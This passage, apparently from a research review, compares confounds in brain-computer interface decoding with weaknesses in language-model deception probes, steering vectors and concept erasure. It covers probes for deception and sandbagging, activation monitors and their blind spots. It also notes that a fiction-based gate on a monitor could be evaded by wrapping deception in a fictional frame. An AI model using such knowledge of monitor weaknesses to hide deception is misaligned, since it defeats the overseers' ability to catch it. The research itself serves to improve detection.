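A 2026 replication on five smaller models (1 to 9 billion parameters) found much worse transfer. It used the same role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging responses, but trained a new probe on each data set instead of on the paired instructions. The mean AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from the same data set. Across 30 transfers to a different data set, the mean was 0.468. This doesn't contradict the original result, because both the models and the training data differed, but it shows that a probe's high score within one of these data sets is a poor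 guide to its score on another.

Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging pulled the average down to 0.468. Their AUROCs were between 0.157 and 0.273, so they usually ranked deceptive answers below honest ones. The other 25 transfers averaged about 0.52. A probe can score so far below 0.5 only if it picks up something that accompanies deception in one data set and honesty in the other, as the difference of means does in the last column of the table at the start of this section.

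Nobody has identified what that is, but a feature of style or format is a plausible candidate, because the role-play data are free conversations and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers. The sandbagging data seem especially likely to contain a shortcut, since probes on even the 1-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on held-out examples. The 70-billion-parameter model wrote all of the responses and the smaller models only read them, so even a perfect probe on a smaller model would have been detecting deception in another model's text.

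### What the training instruction contributes

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested the paired-instruction recipe on Gemma-2-9B with ten deception data sets. The mean AUROC was 0.689, with scores ranging from 0.374 to 0.984. Probes trained directly on each data set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The labels were therefore easy to decode from the activations, although these probes may have used shortcuts specific to each data set.

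To find out what makes the difference, they trained 2,000 probes, varying the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens used. The pair of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in the scores, and each of the other factors for less than 3%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the pair of instructions accounted for 71.0%. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than what the model writes.

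The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. The statements could have little effect because the same ones appeared in both classes. The instructions would also have the largest share if the probes responded to particular words in them or to the act of playing a character. Each factor's share also depends on how widely that factor varied, and the study included dozens of instruction pairs but only three layers.

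Their examples suggest that playing a character does affect the probe's results. The original probe flagged a lot of harmless fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer the model gave while playing a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company's reputation, when a customer asked whether Boeing had known about a software problem before two crashes. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag a truthful answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. That could also explain the score of 0.374, which came from a data set in which models are under pressure to lie.

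They also wrote instructions for 16 specific types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery. Using the best of these for each data set raised the mean AUROC to 0.797. The best single instruction pair, which they chose on separate examples, reached only 0.721. We would expect this gap if deception takes several forms in the activations, because no single probe could then be best for all of them.

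Part of the gap must come from choosing the best probe after seeing the scores. To check this, they picked the best probe on half of each data set and tested it on the other half, where it ranked first again 45% of the time (chance is about 6%). They also generated new conversations for each type of deception. The probe for the matching type ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with three expected by chance. These results are decent evidence that the types differ. But the labels in the new conversations again came from an instruction to deceive or not, so the probes may be recognizing types of instruction rather than types of deception.

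### A new style, and statements that mislead without being false

Sometimes a probe fails simply because new inputs look different from its training data. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 on ordinary test data but fell sharply when the style of the text changed. Adding varied styles to the training data brought the mean AUROC on styles absent from training back to 0.979–0.983.

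The recovery shows that the activations still separated the two classes in the new styles, and that the first probes had used too narrow a direction. The second probes may still not be detecting deception, since a probe that relied on subject matter could have done as well, as with Nayan and colleagues' paraphrases.

The paper also tests whether the model's uncertainty about its next word is a confound. Regressing this uncertainty out of the scores changed the AUROC by at most 0.004, so it probably isn't what these probes detect. A single direction reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes that used five or more dimensions recovered the signal. This could be because deception takes several forms or because the probes rely on several shortcuts.

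In other cases the probe works as designed, but its target is too narrow for the job. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, asked whether probes for truth can catch statements that mislead without being false. The test had 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one and a misleading one. For example, a misleading reply to a question about what hippos eat is that most African predators hunt antelope and zebras. Berger trained one set of probes on isolated statements and another on the same statements as answers to questions, and tested each in the matching format. The table shows how often they flagged each kind of answer:

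| Model | Training format | False | Misleading | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Questions and answers | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | Statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | Questions and answers | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Questions and answers | 80% | 64% | 5% |

A truth probe is correct when it does not flag a true but misleading statement. But the probes trained on statements flagged about half of the misleading ones, at least twice the rate for honest answers. Some of the misleading statements are fairly obscure, such as one about what the company Broadcom first manufactured, and the models may not have learned the relevant facts, which could explain some of the flags.

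Training on questions and answers raised the detection of misleading answers by 16 to 26 points. Berger suggests that these probes may have picked up deceptiveness as well as truth. A simpler possibility is that the probes responded to a poor fit between question and answer. Misleading answers often fail to address the question, while honest answers and lies both address it directly. This might be why Mistral's probe flagged misleading answers more often than lies. Adding replies that are true and off-topic but wouldn't mislead anyone would test this explanation.

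### Telling the causes apart

Neither the linear form of the probes nor training on text that the model did not produce itself can fully explain these failures. Researchers at the AI developer Anthropic got open models to tell their own lies in 12 settings, then fine-tuned the same models to answer whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 for the kinds of lies used in training but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 for other kinds, even though a fine-tuned model is much more flexible than a linear probe.

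The size of a drop in performance gives some indication of its cause. If a new style adds the same vector to every activation, a linear probe's scores all shift by the same amount. The AUROC doesn't change, but a fixed threshold may flag everything or nothing. A new style can lower the AUROC only if it affects honest and deceptive examples differently or varies within the test set. If the new data contain a form of deception whose direction is unrelated to the probe's, the AUROC should be near 0.5. An AUROC far below 0.5 is the best sign of a confound, although two forms of deception could in principle have opposite directions.

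Follow-up experiments can test each explanation more directly. Researchers can isolate the effect of style by rewriting the original test examples in the new style and changing nothing else. If the probe's performance stays the same, they can train a probe on both kinds of deception together and test it on whole data sets held out of training. Success would mean that the two kinds share some feature the probe can detect, and researchers could then edit only the confounds to check whether that feature is deception.

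Transfer tests carry over well from BCIs to language models, where researchers can run many more of them because the tests need only text. A probe that fails to transfer isn't ready for the new setting, though the test doesn't show why it failed. Successful transfer rules out only the confounds that changed between the two data sets.

### Blocking commands in a race

While a BCI is in use, nobody can compare each command with a correct label. One safeguard is gating, which blocks the output whenever a separate sensor detects an artifact.

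The Cybathlon is an international competition for people with disabilities who use assistive technology. In its BCI race, pilots with severe paralysis send mental commands to a running figure on a screen. The rules require that only brain signals drive the figure, so each team must remove or reject artifacts. *The Cybathlon BCI race* (Perdikis, Tonin and colleagues, 2018) describes how the winning team used gating to do this. The team's two pilots imagined or attempted movements of both hands or both feet. Sensors beside the eyes, between them and on the forehead recorded eye and face activity. When this activity exceeded a threshold, the software blocked all commands for a set interval.

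This gate should catch blinks and strong facial contractions, but it used only activity between 1 and 10 Hz. The pilots' decoders relied mostly on activity between 18 and 32 Hz, where forehead muscle activity also peaks. Signals from mild, steady tension could therefore have reached the decoders without triggering the gate.

In about a quarter of one pilot's runs late in training, the recordings contained an unexplained fast component at three electrodes. It may have got past the gate, and it affected two of the features used to control the figure. Perdikis and colleagues later removed it with a cleaning algorithm and found that the pilot had still improved over the months. They also found the same brain pattern in sessions without the component. The component therefore probably wasn't responsible for the pilot's control, though the evidence for this comes from the later analysis rather than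 the gate.

Gating can't help when the brain signal disappears. The other pilot set the fastest time of the competition in the morning, 90 seconds, but needed 190 seconds in the final a few hours later. With no commands at all, the race would have taken 162 seconds. The decoder failed because the brain pattern for imagined hand movements had vanished. A language model with fixed weights won't change like this between morning and afternoon, but its inputs may change, and its developer may replace it with a new version.

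Gating also reduces the time the system is available. If each blink blocked commands for one second, a user blinking at a normal rate would be unable to send commands 20% to 30% of the time. Fatourechi and colleagues therefore preferred to accept a few more errors.

### Monitoring language models in use

Developers have a growing reason to monitor activations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*), so a monitor that reads only the text could miss more of what it is doing. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

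Tools of this kind can develop blind spots. Bersia and Gaintseva studied activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They asked oracles to name the secret words in their guessing-game models. In the setting with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same word named it only 35% of the time. A linear probe could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to name it.

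In this experiment, training a monitor on the model it would watch made the monitor worse at reporting the one thing that was always present, even though such training seems like the obvious way to avoid a change in the inputs. The experiment covers only five words and one base model, so it isn't clear how general the problem is. But anyone who trains a monitor this way would do well to test it on something that was present throughout training.

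Because deception is rare, a monitor can also raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe detects 90% of deceptive conversations but also flags 1% of honest ones. In a million conversations, it would raise about 90 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. A confound makes false alarms more common for some users than for others. For example, a probe that responds to fiction could flag almost every message from a novelist.

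Gating such a probe with a second classifier that detects fiction and cancels the alarm would be riskier than the Cybathlon team's gating of its BCI. If a BCI blocks a command during a blink, the user can wait a moment and try again, but a cancelled alarm may let a deceptive response through. Anyone who knew about the gate could also evade the monitor by using a fictional frame. It would be safer to send conversations classified as fiction to a different check.

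### When a confounded decoder is good enough

Whether a confound matters depends on what the decoder is for. McDermott and colleagues separated the EEG of stroke patients into components that looked like brain activity and components that looked like muscle or eye activity. They then used each set to identify which of five head and arm movements a patient was making. Decoding from the artifact components was 70% accurate with one method and 81% with another, compared with 56% and 69% for the brain components. A procedure that only maximizes accuracy will therefore tend to select artifacts.

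McDermott and colleagues say using a muscle signal may be acceptable for a wheelchair or a system for choosing letters. As with the forehead-operated pointer, any signal is usable as long as the muscles keep working. Using the same muscle signal in the Cybathlon would break the rules.

Therapy is different because in some treatments the effect of stimulating the brain depends on the phase of a brain rhythm. A decoder that responded to neck tension would trigger stimulation at the wrong times, and the mistake would be hard to notice because the BCI would seem to be working. Cleaning the data first may not be enough. McDermott and colleagues removed the artifact components from one patient's data, then applied a standard method for finding the signals that best separate the movements. The strongest signal still looked like eye movement.

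The same distinction applies to probes. A developer could use a probe that detects multiple-choice layout to remove benchmark questions from chat logs, as long as the benchmarks are multiple-choice and ordinary users rarely write that way. But even if the probe made no errors on those logs, it would not show a researcher whether a model can detect that it is being tested.

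## Steering and other interventions

A probe's high accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe reads. Steering, which adds the probe's direction to the model's activations, seems to settle this, because a direction that the rest of the network ignored could not change the output. If the model's behavior shifts toward the concept, it is natural to conclude that the probe had found the concept.

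The argument does show that the model responds to something along the direction, but that need not be the concept. Suppose the steering vector v is the sum of a part t that comes from the concept and a part n that comes from a confound, and that the strength α is small enough for their effects to add. If g holds the change in behavior per unit step along each coordinate, then

change in behavior ≈ α(g · t + g · n)

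A positive result shows only that the sum is positive. The model might not use the concept at all, so that g · t is zero, and still behave as predicted because of n. This is a realistic worry because the difference of means in the earlier worked example moves the confound by 0.8 of a flip. A result of zero is also ambiguous, because the two parts may cancel out.

Steering can appear to confirm a probe that has decoded a confound. A logical argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if the conclusion is absurd. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B recognized 99.6% of valid arguments with plausible content but only 26.4% of those with implausible content. Steering along a plausibility vector changed models' judgments of validity, so a researcher who had mistaken it for a validity vector would have seen the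 effect they expected.

A probe's direction can also encode the model's answer. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), a probe learned to distinguish a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. The paper points out that the probe may have detected which answer the model was about to give, since the models got almost all contradictions wrong and did well on entailments. Steering along such a direction could change the answer without changing any reasoning behind it.

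### Steering concepts in 17 models

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested steering in 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. To get a direction for Paris, they averaged a model's activations for a few sentences about Paris and subtracted the average for ten neutral sentences. They then added the direction while the model processed neutral prompts, and measured how much more likely words such as "Paris" and "Eiffel" became. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was writing a story about a woman looking out at her garden. With the Paris direction added, she looked out at a Parisian street and the Eiffel Tower. At a higher strength, the model just repeated "Parisian".

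Wu and colleagues first used the same raw strength in every model, to see what this common way of measuring would produce. The effect grew steadily across five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, as if steerability emerged with scale, though no earlier study had claimed this. But the same raw strength is a different intervention in each model, because the length of the added vector varied from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, with no consistent relation to model size.

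They therefore applied four controls:

| Control | What they did | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out selection | Chose the layer and strength on some concepts and tested them on others | A setting that works by luck |
| Relative strength | Made the added vector a fixed share of the activation's length | A harder push in some models than in others |
| Specificity and opposite direction | Required the Paris direction to favor Paris words over Tokyo words, the Tokyo direction to do the reverse, and random directions to do neither | Effects that any push would have |
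| Nulls | Compared scores with those from shuffled labels or made-up concepts, and computed confidence intervals | Chance |

For relative strength, they replaced the activation h with

h′ = h + c‖h‖ · d/‖d‖

where d is the concept's direction, ‖h‖ is the length of h, and c is the chosen share. The next table shows what share of concepts passed the specificity tests in the Qwen3 models. The fixed setting was a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, with c = 1. The effect is the average rise in the log-probability of the concept's words relative to the control's words.

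| Parameters | Passed, fixed setting | Passed, held-out selection | Effect, held-out selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50% | 71% | 9.4 |
| 1.7 billion | 88% | 100% | 17.2 |
| 4 billion | 25% | 79% | 6.9 |
| 8 billion | 50% | 79% | 13.2 |
| 14 billion | 25% | 75% | 13.1 |

Every model responded best to steering at a later layer than the fixed setting used, about 80% of the way through the model, although steering appears to work worse in larger models at the fixed setting. With held-out selection, the effect was significantly above zero in all five models and rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73). This trend is not significant, but a moderate increase remains possible. Wu and colleagues also found a significant effect in all five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, which they tested with fewer combinations of layer and strength.

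They attribute the original trend to the combination of raw units, a fixed setting and a measure based only on the first token, and say that correcting any one of these removes it. The evidence for this is fairly weak. With raw units, a fixed setting and the stricter measure, the slope was 0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.62 that only just includes zero. In the same comparison, the interval for the fully corrected version ran from −2.87 to 4.05, which is too wide to show much.

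The researchers steered models of different sizes at different strengths, which would confound the comparison between sizes even if every direction represented exactly the concept it was named after. Correcting the strength therefore provides no evidence about what the Paris direction represents.

Of the four controls, only the specificity test provides evidence about what a direction represents. A direction that represented cities in general should favor Paris no more than Tokyo. The test is easier to pass for some other pairs, such as piano and dinosaur, because a direction for musical instruments in general would favor "piano". The test also can't distinguish a concept from its vocabulary, because a direction that only made the scored words more likely would pass. Some of the sentences used to build the directions describe the concept without naming it, but one of these for Paris mentions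 the Eiffel Tower, and "Eiffel" is one of the scored words. Wu and colleagues suggest leaving the concept's name out when building the direction and measuring effects that don't depend on particular words.

They consider another of their results the most robust. A linear probe decoded the coordinates of 45 cities in all 17 models, with an R² of about 0.43 to 0.68, and this result didn't depend on steering. But they compared the probe only with a shuffled-label baseline, which a probe that reads the spelling of names would also beat. Garg's spelling classifier reached 0.61 on a different set of places. It might do much worse with only 45 cities to learn from, but the shuffled-label comparison can't show whether it would.

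### Answer letters

An average effect can hide opposite effects on different inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested vectors for 40 data sets, most of them about a single behavior or trait, on two chat models. Each example was a question with two answers, labeled A and B, one of which showed the behavior. They computed each vector from the difference between the activations at the two answers. The answer showing the behavior was A in half of the examples and B in the other half, to keep the vector from representing the letter.

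In several data sets, nearly half of the inputs moved in the wrong direction. How far an input moved often depended on whether A or B stood for the behavior, or on whether "Yes" or "No" did. The letter associated with larger shifts differed between data sets, so a general bias toward one letter doesn't fully explain the effect. Tan and colleagues suspect that the vectors partly encode such features instead of the behavior.

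Their results look much like what a vector for the letter A would produce. Suppose a vector raises the score for the behavior by s and also makes the model favor A by k. The total effect is s + k when A stands for the behavior and s − k when B does. If k is larger than s, half of the inputs move in the wrong direction, even though the average effect, s, may well be positive. Balancing the letters removes their correlation with the behavior, but the letter and behavior directions can still overlap in the activations, as they did in Klein's simulation. The data don't prove this explanation, because the model might also respond more strongly to the same vector when one of the letters is the right one.

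### Two ethical frameworks, one effect

Balanced letters can't remove a confound that is part of the instruction used to build the vector. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They built each vector by contrasting activations under an instruction to apply the framework with activations under a neutral instruction. They then steered three models while the models discussed moral dilemmas, and another language model scored every response from 0 to 1 for each framework.

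Their main measure is selectivity:

selectivity = change in the target framework's score − change in the rival's score

Asking for a framework in words gave a selectivity of about 0.75 to 1. When Xu and Sun used steering instead, the two vectors led to scores within a few hundredths of each other, and the researchers could rule out an average difference as large as 1/12 in any of the three models. The two vectors often produced identical responses.

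The Kantian and utilitarian instructions both tell the model to apply an ethical framework, and the neutral instruction doesn't. This shared content accounts for most of both vectors, and only 5% to 8% of their squared length distinguishes Kant from utilitarianism. A researcher who scored only the Kantian framework could have seen the Kantian vector raise that score without learning that the utilitarian vector raised it too.

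The vectors in the main experiment were at most half as long as the difference that the instructions made, so they may have been too weak to have much effect. But vectors up to twice as long as that difference did not separate the frameworks in two of the models either. In the third, two pairs reached the margin, but only because both vectors moved the scores in the same direction and one moved them further. The same method did separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one, so it can find a specific effect. The main weakness is the scoring, because a second language model agreed only weakly with the first about how Kantian a response was.

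### Removing a concept

Researchers can also delete a concept from the activations and check whether the model can still do its task. Elazar and colleagues (2021) introduced amnesic probing, which deletes the concept with INLP, a procedure that removes one probe direction after another until new linear probes fail. Other studies remove only a single probe's direction, and *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains why that isn't enough.

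Suppose a model stores the same yes-or-no variable y in two coordinates, so that its activation is h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first. Deleting the first coordinate leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y perfectly. The deletion disrupts the model's behavior if later layers use the first coordinate, and has no effect if they use the second. Neither result shows whether the model's behavior depends on y, because y is still present in the second coordinate in both cases.

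Jiang found this pattern in small models trained on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones. After a single direction was removed, newly trained probes were about as accurate as before. INLP had a much larger effect. On the odd-or-even task, it reduced the above-chance accuracy of two pretrained models, with 130 and 160 million parameters, by 89% and 71%, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3%. INLP removed 256 of the 768 dimensions but often left the variable partly readable. In one even smaller model, no linear probe could read the variable after the removal, but the model still solved the task, perhaps because it also stored the variable in a nonlinear form.

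The random subspaces show that the damage came from removing what the probes read. They don't show that it came from removing the concept. Take the earlier worked example, where T and N agree in 90% of cases and h = (T, 2N) plus noise. Suppose the model ignores T and bases its behavior on the second coordinate, from whose sign it gets N right 98% of the time. Researchers who have never thought of N now use LEACE to erase T. Because T and N usually agree, the erasure halves N's contribution to the second coordinate and adds a contribution from T in the opposite direction:

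new second coordinate ≈ 0.98N − 0.78T + noise

The model now gets N right only 62% of the time. The researchers would see a large drop in accuracy after removing a concept the model never used. Erasing T separately for each value of N would leave the second coordinate unchanged, but that requires labels for N and examples in which T and N disagree.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) divides activations into many separate features and removes some of them. Removing features that only the probe used shifted the probe's score about five times as much as removing features that both the probe and the model used, but removing the shared features had more effect on the model's answers. A probe's own score is therefore a poor measure of whether a removal has worked. Removing the shared features changed 90 of 800 true-or-false judgments, 86 of them from true to false. The paper interprets this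 as the loss of a signal for truth, though a new preference for the word "false" would produce much the same result.

The result also depends on how researchers choose what to remove. Wu and colleagues switched off neurons that seemed specific to Chinese or to English. They first ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's predictions. Switching off the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but switching off the English neurons reliably hurt English more in only five. They then ranked neurons by how strongly they responded to each language and repeated the test on nine models. The effect was significant for each language in seven of the nine.

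### When an intervention has no effect

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports removing directions for capitulation, in which a model gives up its answer under pressure. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 made no difference, while removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate of capitulation by 4.8 percentage points. The direction with the lowest score had passed a permutation test, so statistical significance didn't guarantee that removal would have an effect. But each removal targeted a single direction, so Jiang's objection applies, and the models may have had the same information elsewhere.

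Steering can also fail because the dose is too small or because the experiment cannot detect the effect. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a direction that decoded truth perfectly had no consistent effect when added at up to 8.6% of the typical activation's length, a small dose compared with the 20% that made Llama include the Eiffel Tower in its story. In the condition tested, the model gave no truthful answers even without steering, so the experiment could not have detected a decrease.

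Sometimes the model may not use the information yet. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) followed models through training and found that variables became readable before interventions along the same directions affected behavior. It observed no case of the reverse order.

### Why steering a cursor did not prove brain control

A BCI user watches the cursor and adjusts the signal that moves it. Moving the cursor up at will shows only that the user can change the decoded signal somehow, even though it looks like a successful causal test. McFarland and colleagues' users F and G, for example, seem to have changed the signal at first by tensing their foreheads, which the feedback rewarded just as it rewarded a stronger brain rhythm.

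Language-model researchers create a similar loop when they choose the layer, strength or vector that changes behavior most. If the confound has a stronger effect than the concept, they will tend to choose a setting that works through the confound. Testing the choice on held-out examples helps rule out a setting that worked by chance, but a confound that affects behavior will usually affect it on those examples too.

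Direct brain stimulation is closer to steering. An electric current or magnetic pulse applied to the right part of the cortex can make a hand twitch, which shows that activity there can cause the movement. However, stimulation activates many neurons, including some whose fibers only pass through the area. A magnetic pulse also makes a click and can be felt on the scalp, so researchers compare it with sham stimulation that imitates these side effects.

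When neither kind of intervention is possible, researchers can check whether decoding accuracy correlates with behavior. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) found that, across 32 language models, a grammar probe's accuracy did not reliably predict how well the model could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one grammatical task, even a control probe designed to ignore grammar predicted this ability well. Such correlations are weaker evidence than an intervention, because a better model may do better on both measures for unrelated reasons.

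Researchers can intervene far more precisely on language models than on brains. They can set every coordinate of an activation, repeat the run on the same input, and try hundreds of control vectors. But they can add an exact vector v without knowing what it represents, and they can't identify the cause of a change in behavior from the change alone.

### Scoring the concept and the confound separately

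McFarland and colleagues had to measure muscle activity separately from the cursor's movement. Steering experiments can similarly score each response separately for the concept and for a named confound, then compare the changes in both scores with those produced by random vectors of the same length. If the vector comes from a probe for "this is a test", researchers could add it while the model answers open-ended requests, then record how often the model treats the request as a test and how often it replies with a single letter, as if to a multiple-choice question.

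| Concept score | Confound score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes more than with random vectors | Does not | The vector affects the concept without this confound |
| Changes more than with random vectors | Does too | Either part of the vector could be responsible |
| Does not | Changes more than with random vectors | The vector works mainly through the confound |
| Does not | Does not | The vector is too weak, or the model doesn't use it |

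Xu and Sun's experiment is the closest precedent for this test, with a rival framework in place of the confound. They also show how to support a claim of no effect, by setting in advance the smallest change that would matter and collecting enough responses to rule out a change that large.

The second score is still necessary when the effect on the concept is strong. Klein also tested the service probes on restaurant reviews in which crowd workers had reversed the opinion of the service. The most accurate probes all responded about as much as they should, by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap between classes, but their responses to a changed opinion of the food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89. Steering vectors may well vary just as much.

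Random vectors are necessary because disruption can favor one score over another. In Xu and Sun's models, random vectors lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one, which could be mistaken for a small Kantian effect. The random vectors must also be as long as the vector being tested. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) studied whether an AI agent asks the user a question or goes ahead, and moved activations along a probe's direction to a value typical of the other class. It did the same along random directions, but the two classes hardly differ along those, so the activations barely moved. As the paper acknowledges, a push in any direction might have changed the decision if it had been as large as the one along the probe's direction.

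The number of random vectors limits how low the p-value can be. If a vector beats all of 20 random ones, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Sahoo and colleagues' vector did not beat all 20. With 99 random vectors, the p-value could be as low as 0.01.

*Human Interventions as Labels* also has a control that helps when both scores change. It built a separate "style" direction by instructing the agent always to ask or never to ask, then tested whether moving activations along that direction had the same effect. For the test-detection probe, researchers could build a layout vector from the same requests in two formats. If this vector produced as many single-letter replies as the original one but didn't make the model treat requests as tests, layout probably wouldn't explain the original effect.

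The confound might still change inside the model without showing in the response. For example, a stronger representation of exam format could make the model more careful without making it answer in letters. The scoring can also have its own confound. If a language model does the scoring and treats a single-letter reply as evidence that the model thinks it is being tested, the two scores will rise together whatever the steering vector does. Researchers can check for this before steering by asking the model directly for one change without the other. If the scores still don't separate, steering can't separate them either.
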